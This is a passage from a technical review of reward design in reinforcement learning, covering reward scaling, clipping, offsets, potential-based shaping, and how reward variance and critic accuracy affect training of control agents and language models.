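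Compression can change which action looks best when outcomes are random, because averaging compressed values generally gives a different result from compressing their average. Suppose two actions each end the episode. One gives a reward of 1,000 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, while the other always gives 100. The table shows what a critic would estimate with unlimited training.

| Training method | Gamble | Safe action | Preferred action |
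|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, with or without PopArt | 400 | 100 | Gamble |
| Rewards clipped to 1 | 0.4 | 1 | Safe action |
| Raw rewards, errors clipped to 1 | 0.67 | 100 | Safe action |
| Squared error on symlog values | 14.9 | 100 | Safe action |

DQN clipped its errors as well as its rewards, and the third row shows the effect of error clipping alone. A win pushes the estimate v up by at most 1, while a loss pulls it down by v. The estimate stops moving when 0.4 × 1 = 0.6 × v, at v = 0.67. If the rewards were 1,000 times smaller, the errors would never reach the limit and the critic would correctly rate the gamble higher. Multiplying the reward by a constant can therefore change the learned policy when errors are clipped.

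In the last row, the average compressed value of the gamble is 0.4 × 6.9 = 2.8, which converts back to 14.9. This bias may do little harm in games where the same action nearly always has the same result.

Classification can handle large values without the bias. The critic assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values, called bins, and its estimate is the average of those values weighted by their probabilities. In "two-hot" encoding, a target of 2.3 between bins at 2 and 3 becomes a weight of 0.7 on the first and 0.3 on the second. The gradient for each output is the predicted probability minus the target weight, so it stays between −1 and 1 however large the reward is. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists a version of this loss with exponentially spaced bins among DreamerV3's robustness techniques. If the bins hold uncompressed values, the estimate for the gamble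 is the correct 400.

DreamerV3 learned many kinds of tasks with the same settings, but it combined these techniques with a learned model of the environment, a larger network and other changes. Sullivan and colleagues tested the techniques separately by adding them to PPO on 57 Atari games and 35 simulated control tasks. On Atari with clipped rewards, PPO with all the techniques scored about the same as ordinary PPO. With raw rewards, the techniques recovered most of the performance that ordinary PPO loses without clipping.

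Symlog accounted for most of that recovery. When rewards were already in a reasonable range, including on the control tasks, it did slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Two-hot encoding hurt performance in nearly every test, even with symlog.

Part of the problem may have been the placement of the bins. Without symlog, Sullivan and colleagues spread 255 bins between −15,000 and 15,000 for all the raw-reward games, 118 points apart. Returns in Surround never exceed 10, so every positive return falls between the same two bins. But in Breakout, the agent's score fell only slightly even when the bins covered too narrow a range, just 1. PPO can apparently play that game well with a poor critic, so the scores in this study are a weak measure of the critics' accuracy.

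In *Stop Regressing* (2024), Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues reported more positive results with classification. They spread each target over several neighbouring bins and got better results than with squared error on Atari and a range of other tasks. This method also beat two-hot encoding, so the benefit depends on how a method turns values into classes, not just on replacing regression with classification.

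These remedies have since become routine in some learners, but not in all. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a study of safe reinforcement learning, kept DreamerV3's return normalisation in its image-based agents. This method divides returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but only when that range is above 1, to avoid amplifying noise. It would therefore not rescale the corridor's goal reward, or the same reward divided by 1,000. Similarly, in Luo's experiments, PopArt let A2C learn from very large rewards but not from very small ones. Plain PPO remained vulnerable to reward size in the trading game. Designers still have to check reward size unless they know that their learner corrects for both overly large and overly small rewards.

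### Constant offsets

Adding a constant to every reward can make learning as hard for a critic as multiplying every reward by a constant. In a task that never ends, adding c raises every value by c/(1 − γ), which is 10c at γ = 0.9 and 1,000c at γ = 0.999. The ranking of policies stays the same, but the critic has to learn a large offset that is irrelevant to choosing actions.

Even a reward without an added constant has this problem if its average is not zero. Suppose entering the goal returns the learner to the far end of the corridor, so the task never ends. Walking straight to the goal then earns 1 every forty steps. At γ = 0.999, the values range from 24.5 at the far end to 25.5 beside the goal. If we subtract the average reward of 0.025 from the reward at every step, the values range from about −0.5 to 0.5.

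*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) tested learners that estimate the average reward as they go and subtract it. Centering improved performance at commonly used discount factors, and more so as the discount factor approached 1. Shifting all rewards by a constant made standard methods much worse but did not affect the centered ones. Like any constant offset, the subtraction is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only in a task that never ends.

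For tasks that end, Schaul and colleagues tried starting the critic's constant term at the average return. Skiing gives a large penalty at every step, and a critic that started near zero needed up to 500 million frames to learn the average value. Starting at the average return removed this delay, and the score began to rise earlier. The agent passed human performance within 2 billion frames, compared with 78 billion for the earlier Agent57.

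This is one of the few benchmark results that directly link slow learning to a measured critic error. Correcting the critic's starting value sped up learning while the reward, the game and the optimal policy stayed the same. However, the result comes from preliminary experiments on one game, with three runs per setting.

### What long stretches of zero reward do to a network

After training on only zero rewards, a neural network may learn more slowly than a new one when a reward arrives, although a table of values can still learn as fast as a new table. While every reward is zero, the critic's correct prediction is zero in every state. Training can produce these predictions by shrinking the output weights or by making the network's internal features similar for all states. Shrunken output weights pass only weak gradients to the earlier layers when the first reward comes, and similar features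 cause an update for one state to raise the predictions for all the others.

In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) took networks from different points in training and gave them new targets to fit. Networks could lose the ability to fit new targets as training went on, and sparse rewards made this worse. To counter this, they added extra outputs and trained them to stay close to their initial predictions, which keeps the features varied. This helped on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that gives almost no early rewards.

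The remedy leaves the reward unchanged, so the optimal policy stays the same. The experiments measured how well a network can fit targets in general, not its error on the true values of the game. Still, they show that sparse rewards can cause problems beyond exploration, since a learner may find the reward and then be unable to use it. This could have contributed to Luo's result on DeepSea, where A2C usually found the reward at depth 14 but never learned to reach it, though Luo did not test this explanation.

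Shaping gives the critic non-zero targets from the first step, so it might prevent this damage. The shaping trials described below measure how quickly agents learn and how well they perform, so they do not test this possibility.

### Choosing the offset and scale of a potential

Potential-based shaping cannot change which policies are optimal, but its effect on early learning depends on details that the theorem behind this guarantee does not cover. Müller and Kudenko studied one of them, a constant added to the potential, in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). An agent that stores its values in a table could get the same effect from its starting values, but these are hard to set in a neural network, so adjusting the potential is often easier.

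The offset matters because it can make the shaping reward negative for a step toward the goal. Suppose the potential in the corridor rises by d with each step toward the goal. With γ = 0.9, a step forward from a cell with potential x earns a shaping reward of 0.9d − 0.1x, and a step back earns −0.9d − 0.1x. The first is positive and the second negative only if x is between −9d and 9d. The potentials of the forty cells span 39d, so no offset can give the right signs in more than 18 cells. With γ = 0.99, the limits are −99d and 99d, and a suitable offset gives the right signs in all forty.

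Müller and Kudenko found that shifting the potential sped up learning in grid worlds and, with neural networks, in two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Mountain Car. The shift does not change the optimal policy. It helps mainly by changing exploration, because the sign of the first shaping rewards determines which actions an inexperienced learner repeats.

The scale of the potential also matters. If the potential is zero at the goal, the last step earns the goal reward minus the previous cell's potential. If that potential is larger than the goal reward, the learner treats entering the goal as a loss until its value estimates have adjusted.

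### Using the critic's own estimate as the potential

A designer who has no good potential function could use the critic's current value estimate. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) set the potential to η times the estimated value V. They prove convergence in the tabular case and report faster training on Atari games.

The method changes less than it may seem to. For a critic that estimates state values, the shaped error is

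r + γηV(s′) − ηV(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) = r + γ(1 + η)V(s′) − (1 + η)V(s).

This is the ordinary error of a critic that predicts (1 + η)V, so the shaping is equivalent to multiplying the critic's output by 1 + η. This scaling changes how far each update moves the predictions.

Learners that estimate action values, such as DQN, behave differently because the potential depends on the best action, while each update applies to the action taken. If learning converges, the state values are divided by 1 + η, while the action gaps and the optimal policy stay the same. With η = 1, the value beside the corridor's goal falls from 1 to 0.5, and the gap there remains 0.19. The gaps become larger relative to the values, which could help an imprecise critic, but faster training alone does not show whether the critic became more accurate or just took larger steps.

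### Potentials from a vision-language model

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) built potentials without hand-written knowledge of the task. They showed pairs of camera images to a vision-language model and asked which image was closer to a goal described in words. They then trained a small network on the answers and turned the network's score into a potential between 0 and 0.9, just below the goal reward of 1. As the potential changed during training, they recalculated the shaping rewards in the agent's stored experience.

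The agents controlled simulated robot arms in tasks such as pressing a button or opening a microwave. Without shaping, runs that reached the goal by chance soon learned the optimal policy, while many others never reached it. This suggests that the main difficulty with the sparse reward was exploration rather than fitting its values.

Shaping sped up learning on all five tasks in the main comparison. An earlier method that used the model's preferences directly as extra reward helped on two of these tasks but interfered with learning on the other three. The comparison supports using the learned score as a potential rather than as a reward, because errors in the labels can change the best policy only if the score is used as a reward.

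The vision-language model's labels contained many errors. On button-press, it picked the correct image 59.4% of the time, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same position. The agent still learned faster on that task with shaping than with a dense reward that people had written using extra information about the task. On two other tasks, where the labels were no better than chance, shaping improved only slightly on the sparse reward.

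A further experiment suggests that correct guidance accounted for only part of the benefit. Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with artificial labels of fixed accuracy and ran each version 20 times on a door-opening task. Higher accuracy led to faster learning, with clear gains from 60% upwards. But even agents whose labels were always wrong did better than the sparse baseline after a slow start, possibly because any shaping reward makes the agent explore more widely.

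The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policy, and Müller and Kudenko scored the agents by their return on the original sparse reward. They did not measure the critic's error, so the results are good evidence that rough potentials can help exploration but not much evidence about whether shaped values are easier to fit.

### When shaping destabilises learning

Goodall and Belardinelli report a less favourable result in an additional experiment. Their method trains one policy to earn reward and a second to avoid breaking a safety rule. A small automaton tracks how close the agent is to a violation, and they used its states to shape the cost for the second policy. They tried two potentials on one grid world, using only learners that stored their values in tables.

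The first potential came from automatically solving a simplified task on the automaton. It made learning slightly unstable, and the agent ended with a suboptimal policy. The second potential was the length of the shortest path back to the automaton's starting state. It made learning more stable and led to the best result. With another algorithm, which subtracts a multiple of the safety cost from the reward, the automatic potential did even worse, because the policy became as safe as possible but received no reward. The path-based potential improved both safety and reward.

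The values were stored in tables, so a network's inability to represent them cannot explain the failures. The theorem may not fully apply to the safety policy, because its costs are not discounted before a violation, while the shaping term contains a discount factor γ below 1. Every step spent in a state with potential v therefore lowers the total cost by (1 − γ)v. The automatic potential is highest close to a violation, so it would encourage the policy to stay there. The path-based potential has the same mismatch and still helped, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Goodall and Belardinelli measured reward and safety during training, but not the error in the learned values.

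Other parts of a modern learner can also undo the guarantee. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) notes that its conditions need checking when the learner uses stored experience, learned critics or reward normalisation. Bahrpeyma also describes the relation between how fast a shaping signal changes and how stable the learner remains as unresolved.

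Clipping can stop shaping rewards from cancelling over a round trip. Suppose a wrong step sends the learner back to the far end of the corridor, the potential rises by 0.5 per cell, and γ is close to 1. Advancing ten cells adds about 5 in shaping rewards and the fall back subtracts about 5, so the round trip gains nothing. If the learner clips its rewards to between −1 and 1, the fall subtracts only 1 and each round trip gains about 4. The learner is then rewarded for repeating the trip, which is the same kind of error that made the simulated bicycle ride in circles.

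Using a potential does not guarantee safety either. *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) designs rewards for choosing treatments in intensive care. Its reward is the change in a health potential minus a penalty for treatment. This replaces the reward for survival instead of adding to it, so there is no original reward whose optimal policy the theorem could preserve. Summed over an episode, the reward depends only on the patient's initial and final potential and the treatment penalties. The resulting policies scored at least 60% above the clinicians' baseline on all three tasks, but these scores were estimated from recorded data, not measured by treating patients.

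### When sparse rewards lead to better policies

Dense rewards that are not potential-based can speed up early learning but still produce a worse final policy. Müller and Kudenko suggest this is probably why the hand-written dense reward was outperformed on button-press. It rewarded moving the gripper to the object and the object to its target, which is not quite the same as finishing the task quickly. The dense reward still performed best on most of the other tasks, as they had expected given the extra information it provides.

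Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued for simpler rewards in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*. They compared dense rewards with a constant penalty of −1 at every step until the learner reached the goal. The constant penalty led to better policies, which could outperform policies trained on dense rewards even when scored by those dense rewards. Using only the constant penalty, they also trained four kinds of real robots from camera images within two to three hours.

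Vasan and colleagues call this reward sparse because it gives no hint about the direction of the goal. But it is the same step penalty as in the corridor, and it makes untried actions look attractive to a learner whose values start near zero, so the result does not show that a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere would have worked as well. The dense rewards also had different optimal policies, so the comparison mixes differences in correctness and learnability. The evidence is about the quality of the policies, not the accuracy of the critics.

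The same study found that the untrained policy's success rate was a useful early sign of whether the simple reward would work. If the policy occasionally reached the goal by chance, learning usually succeeded. Müller and Kudenko's robot-arm results fit this pattern, since the runs without shaping either reached the goal and learned quickly or never learned at all.

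## Evidence from training language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually arrives only at the end of the answer. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker can compute it by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running tests. For qualities such as helpfulness, developers first train a reward model on pairs of outputs that people or another AI system have compared, so that the preferred output gets the higher score. In both cases, training samples answers, scores them and makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

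A correct reward can still be hard for a language model to learn from. It may give nearly the same score to everything the model is likely to write, so no answer stands out. If training uses a critic, the critic may also be unable to estimate how likely a half-finished answer is to succeed.

### Ranking accuracy and reward variance

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of output pairs that it puts in the same order as the true preferences. Reward variance captures how far apart the scores are, which accuracy does not measure. For a given prompt, it is the average squared difference between an output's reward and the mean reward, with the outputs drawn from the current policy.

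Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt, and C is better than B, which is better than A.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | |
| Narrow reward | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0098 |
| Wide reward | 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.235 |

Both rewards rank the answers perfectly, and always giving C is the best policy under both. But the narrow reward hardly distinguishes the two answers the model actually gives. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per answer and follows the exact gradient in tiny steps. If training time is the number of steps multiplied by their size, raising the expected reward by 0.3 takes about 3 units under the wide reward and about 70 under the narrow one.

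### Why low variance slows training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general version of this effect. To raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, training needs at least

constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3)

units of time, where the variance is an average over the training prompts at the start of training. The constant depends on the size of the rise, the length of the outputs, the penalty for leaving the original model, and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. The bound holds however accurate the reward model is. It applies to gains in the true reward as well as to gains in the reward model's own score.

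The proof starts from the gradient. Under a softmax policy, each output's contribution to the update is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If all the likely outputs score close to the average, every contribution is small, and so is the gradient. For training to be slow, the gradient must also stay small. Razin and colleagues show that low reward variance keeps the higher derivatives small too, which prevents the gradient from growing quickly.

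In the example, the bound is only 2.9 times larger for the narrow reward, while the actual training times differ by a factor of more than 20. So the theorem rules out fast training at very low variance, but it does not predict how long it will take.

This slowness comes from the policy's flat objective. The theorem assumes exact gradients and involves no critic, so better value estimates would not help, just as they did not help with the weak policy gradients in the corridor.

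A second theorem shows that, for any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward takes arbitrarily long to rise. There is also a reward model that misranks almost every pair of outputs but raises the true reward in a time of order 1/p, where p is the initial probability of some good output. The inaccurate model works faster because it scores that good output far above everything else, while the accurate one gives almost the same score to all the likely outputs. The theorem assumes that the policy has a separate adjustable number for every output, which no real language model has.

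At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training, so Razin and colleagues do not conclude that accuracy is harmful. Accuracy is enough for some uses, such as best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters there, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. The narrow reward would be ideal for that method even though it is poor for gradient training.

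### Experiments with accurate and inaccurate reward models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the "true" reward and trained five others on data it labelled. The five differed in the share of their training data that came from the policy's own outputs rather than from UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts and responses. A sixth reward kept the true ranking but moved the scores closer together. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They put all the rewards on a common scale because multiplying a reward by 10 multiplies its variance by 100. The table shows some of the rewards.

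| Training reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all data from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the reward whose scores were squeezed into a narrow range increased the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner than those from the true reward, and the true reward could start to fall as the policy exploited errors in the learned rewards.

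After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. Its correlation with a simple average of variance and accuracy was highest, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general.

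A further experiment used public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters to train policies of up to about 3 billion. The best reward model depended on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, because high variance makes a policy change quickly whether or not the reward model is accurate. RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

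### Errors that help and errors that trap

A high-variance reward that ranks every answer correctly can still lead a policy to settle on a bad one. Suppose the narrow reward is the true one, so that answer B is almost worthless. Under the wide reward, the initial pull toward B is 38 times the pull toward C, because B is far more common. The policy settles on B, which raises its average reward to about 0.99. C now scores only 0.01 above average and is even rarer than before, so training almost stops. C takes about 70 units of time to reach a probability of one half under the narrow reward, and about 4 million under the wide one.

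*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this trap and uses it to classify the errors in an imperfect reward by how they affect training.

| Type of error | Example | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad output scores above the best one | The policy learns the bad output |
| Harmful | A common bad output gets a middling score | The policy can stall on it |
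| Benign | An output gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | The policy usually avoids it anyway |
| Benign | A very unlikely output gets a wrong score | It has almost no influence |
| Beneficial | A common output of middling quality gets a low score | The policy avoids stalling on it |

A low score is not benign if the output is actually the best one, since the policy would then never learn it.

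Their main theorem covers a case with one best output, one middling output and many bad ones. Let p be the initial probability of the best output. If p is small enough, training on the true reward takes time of at least order p^(−14/13), while lowering the middling output's score to the minimum cuts this to at most order 1/p. The ratio between the two bounds grows without limit as p shrinks, but slowly. Ignoring constants, it is only about 3 when p is one in a million. The example with three answers shows that the actual ratio can be far larger.

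The theorem assumes that learning one output has no direct effect on another, but in a real network, similar outputs share weights. Shang and colleagues show that a middling output need not block progress if its features resemble those of the best output, but can block it permanently if the features are opposed.

They also used the classification to improve ranking accuracy as a measure of reward models. Their harm-aware version ignores a misranked pair if the worse output scores below the policy's average reward, because the policy is unlikely to learn such an output. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and checked which measure best predicted the gain in true reward. The harm-aware version usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to outputs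 that the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help. A developer still can't reliably use such a score to pick the best reward model without running the training.

### When partial credit hurts

The same theory applies to partial credit. If a response must satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb and following another formatting rule, a strict reward gives 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise, while a partial-credit reward gives 0.5 for each constraint satisfied. A response that satisfies both constraints is best under either reward, so the two rewards are equally correct and differ mainly in how easy they are to learn from.

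Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on several pairs of constraints, using either a partial-credit reward or a strict one. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the strict reward led it to learn both. When the initial rates were similar, both rewards tended to work well.

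However, in some cases where the initial success rates were very different, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit but failed with the strict reward. A likely reason is that a strict reward gives no guidance until the model satisfies both constraints by chance. If it satisfies one 80% of the time and the other 2% of the time, independently, only 1.6% of its responses earn any reward. Partial credit removes this exploration problem, but the policy can stall on an output that earns only part of the reward. The initial success rates alone do not determine which problem is worse.

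### What critics learn about unfinished answers

PPO trains a critic alongside the language model to estimate the value of unfinished answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, with no discounting, this value is the probability that the model will complete the answer correctly. Unlike most robots, a language model can restart from any point, so researchers can estimate the true value by having it finish the same partial answer many times.

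*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimated the true value of each step from 256 continuations, using a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The critic's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value for at most 65% of steps. For most of training, the critic picked the best of five possible next steps at close to chance level. Its errors also grew as the solution went on, possibly because early steps resemble the training data and later ones are more varied.

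Yet the critics in these experiments had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, the same mismatch as in the trading game.

Kazemnejad and colleagues then replaced the critic with the average result of nine fresh continuations from each step and left the rest of PPO unchanged. The 7-billion-parameter model reached PPO's best accuracy with 2.8 times fewer updates, and a 1.1-billion-parameter model did so with 9 times fewer. Total training time also fell, by factors of about 1.5 and 3 respectively, even though the extra continuations took time to generate. The reward was the same in both versions, so this is good evidence that poor value estimates had been slowing PPO down.

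Later measurements in *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with this. The paper tested whether a critic could tell if the chance of success had risen or fallen between two points in an answer. The critic was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. In one answer, the model correctly derived sin²x = 0 and then wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The chance of success fell by 0.992 at that step, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

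Li and colleagues traced the critic's flat predictions partly to giving every state in an episode the same target, and they also found them in language models. They identified a second cause that is stronger in text than in a maze. Neighbouring states in an answer differ by only one token, so the critic represents them almost identically, and an update for one state changes its predictions for the others.

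### Training without a critic

Many developers have stopped using critics. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the critic and its optimiser need about 112 gigabytes of memory, according to Kazemnejad and colleagues. The most popular alternative is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives every token in answer i the advantage

(reward of answer i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

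The group mean replaces the critic's baseline, but it is a single value for the whole prompt. A correct step in a failed answer therefore receives the same penalty as the mistake that made the answer fail.

Using the group mean instead of a learned critic may lose less information than it seems. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared value estimates for about 5,000 partial solutions to mathematics problems. The average error was 0.164 for the group mean and 0.161 for a PPO critic on problems it had not seen. The critic's predictions were nearly identical to the group mean, so it added almost no information about individual steps. Each reference value came from only 20 continuations, so part of both errors comes from noise in the reference values.

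Dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO insensitive to reward scale, so multiplying every reward by 1,000 leaves the advantages unchanged. The division also changes how much weight each prompt gets. The table shows the advantages for groups of eight answers with rewards of 0 or 1.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Correct, with division | Wrong, with division | Correct, without division | Wrong, without division |
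|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 | −0.500 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 | −0.875 |

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards triples the advantages for very hard and very easy prompts but only doubles them for prompts of medium difficulty. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division to avoid the reweighting.

Division also removes the difference between the narrow and wide rewards in most groups, because answer C is absent from 92% of groups of eight samples. If a group has five copies of A and three of B, the advantage of B is 1.29 whether B scores 0.01 or 0.99. The narrow reward no longer produces tiny updates, but in these groups GRPO pushes the policy toward B just as hard as under the wide reward. Normalising a small difference in scores amplifies it, even if it is trivial or due to noise.

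When every answer in a group gets the same score, none differs from the group's average, so the prompt contributes nothing to training. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, this happens in about 66% of groups of eight. It also happens often when the model nearly always succeeds, so training with GRPO works most reliably on problems of intermediate difficulty. A reward that gives failed answers varied scores would avoid this, but the policy could then stall on outputs that earn middling scores.

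### Repairing the critic

Several studies from 2026 suggest that the problems with critics come largely from how developers train them. Li and colleagues kept PPO's reward and policy update but trained the critic at only three or four widely spaced points in each answer. On a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6%, compared with 39.3% for GRPO. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 48.5% to 50.5%. The spacing of the points seems to matter as well as their number, because three randomly placed points gave only 36.6% on the smaller model.

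Wang and colleagues instead changed the form of the prediction. Each new token is evidence about whether the answer will succeed, so by Bayes' rule it shifts the log-odds of success. Their critic predicts these shifts and sums them, so that its output tracks changes in value. Policies trained with this critic scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher than PPO on two model sizes. However, in a controlled comparison with a fixed policy, the new critic judged the direction of change correctly only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. This improvement seems too small to explain the gains, so part of the benefit may come from the size of the predicted changes or from other effects on training.

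Li and colleagues trained with λ = 1. At this setting the critic is only a baseline, so a better critic helps by making the updates less noisy.

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) made the values easier for a critic to fit while changing little else. They showed the critic, but not the policy, the reference answer to each problem. The prompt already determines the answer, so the true values stay the same, but the critic no longer has to solve the problem to judge a partial solution. The critic's explained variance rose, and the policy's training reward improved faster. Accuracy on held-out problems also rose faster at first but peaked earlier, which Qi and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a training set of only 1,460 problems.

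They also restricted the critic's predictions to the possible range of rewards and stopped normalising advantages over each batch. Advantages should shrink as a policy approaches the optimum, but dividing them by their standard deviation amplifies the remaining noise. With these changes, PPO-style training with one answer per prompt matched or beat Dr. GRPO with 16. Both methods used the same total number of answers, so the critic-based method used 16 times as many prompts per update, which may partly explain its results.

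The study also describes one way explained variance can mislead. When λ is below 1, the critic's usual training target contains its own earlier predictions. A critic can then score close to 1 by matching those predictions, even if it predicts actual outcomes poorly.

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that standard critics are limited because they estimate value in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, while some value functions require many computations in sequence. In their tests, critics from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had similar errors when fitting the same values, and results varied sharply between random seeds. A critic that wrote out its reasoning before giving a score was more accurate and led to better policies.

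Like the circuit result of Zhu and colleagues, the theoretical argument concerns worst cases. It does not show that values in ordinary mathematics problems are among them. Training settings also matter. In trial runs for *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, increasing the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's raised the critic's explained variance from −39 to 0.11. A value of −39 means that the variance of the critic's errors was 40 times that of the returns.

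All of these repairs change the learner but not the reward. They are good evidence that a critic's quality affects how fast a language model learns from a given reward. They do not test whether a different reward with the same best answers would have been easier for the original critic to fit.

### Rewards for individual steps

Developers can also change the reward by scoring each step of an answer with a process reward model, a network trained on human judgements of steps or on how often continuations from each step succeed. Shan and colleagues object that such scores change the policy's training objective, so the policy can learn to exploit errors in the scores. A value estimate used only as a baseline does not change the objective on average.

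Potential-based shaping would avoid that objection, but it would not help ordinary GRPO. Without discounting, and if the potential is zero at the end of the answer, the shaping rewards add up to minus the potential of the prompt. Every answer in the group starts from the same prompt, so subtracting the group mean removes this amount. Step-level information can therefore help only if the method assigns it to particular steps.

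In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) score the individual steps of formal proofs. The program Lean checks proofs written as a series of commands called tactics and reports where the first error occurs. In a successful proof, every tactic scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and those after it score −0.1. Kim and Yun subtract the group's success rate from each score and add the result to the GRPO advantage at the tactic's first token. Groups in which every proof fails therefore still provide a signal.

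The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks within 32 or 64 attempts, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | MiniF2F, 32 attempts | MiniF2F, 64 attempts | ProofNet, 32 attempts | ProofNet, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| Whole-proof reward only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Whole-proof and tactic rewards | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |

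The tactic rewards helped in three of the four comparisons, but by little more than one percentage point. Design details made a similar difference. With 64 attempts on MiniF2F, the score was 57.8% when every token in a tactic received the tactic's advantage and 58.2% when errors did not count against later tactics.

Kim and Yun model their rewards on potential-based shaping. The ideal potential would be the probability that the proof so far leads to a complete one, which rises with each sound step and drops to zero at the first error. Their scores imitate this pattern. Kim and Yun point out that the rewards along any single proof can be written as differences in some potential, but they do not claim that the method preserves the optimal policy.

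The theorem does not apply, because it requires a potential that depends only on the state. If a failed proof has five tactics and the first error is in the third, its scores add up to −0.4, so the potential at the start would have to be 0.4. A successful proof of the same length scores 5 in total, so the potential at the start would have to be −5. Both proofs start from the same statement, so no single potential can produce both sets of scores.

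Checking each step for errors also misses steps that are valid but useless. On a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the trained model substituted particular numbers into an equation for an unknown function, then called a tactic that handles only linear arithmetic on integers. The call failed and received the larger penalty. The substitutions contained no errors, so they received the smaller penalty, although they did not bring the proof any closer to completion.

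## Studies of people who write rewards and give preferences

Most designers settle on a reward by watching what a learner does with it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year. Of these, 22 had refined it by trial and error, and only 10 had started from a performance objective for the task. Thirteen had changed the reward to get training past an unsatisfactory plateau.

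A designer who works this way uses the same numbers both to define the task and to help a particular learner. A change that speeds up learning looks like an improvement even if it also changes the task.

### Thousands of rewards for one small game

Booth and colleagues measured how much a reward's usefulness depends on the learner. They used Hungry Thirsty, a grid game that lasts 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step. Its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry, which requires having just eaten. A reward for this game is a list of four numbers:

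[hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]

The score itself corresponds to [0, 0, 1, 1].

They gave each number one of nine values from −1 to 1 and removed the lists that obviously encode the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained Q-learning on each reward ten times under several settings, and also trained four algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written. In each case they ranked the rewards by the agent's total score during training, then compared the rankings using Kendall correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

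| Rewards | Settings or algorithms compared | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
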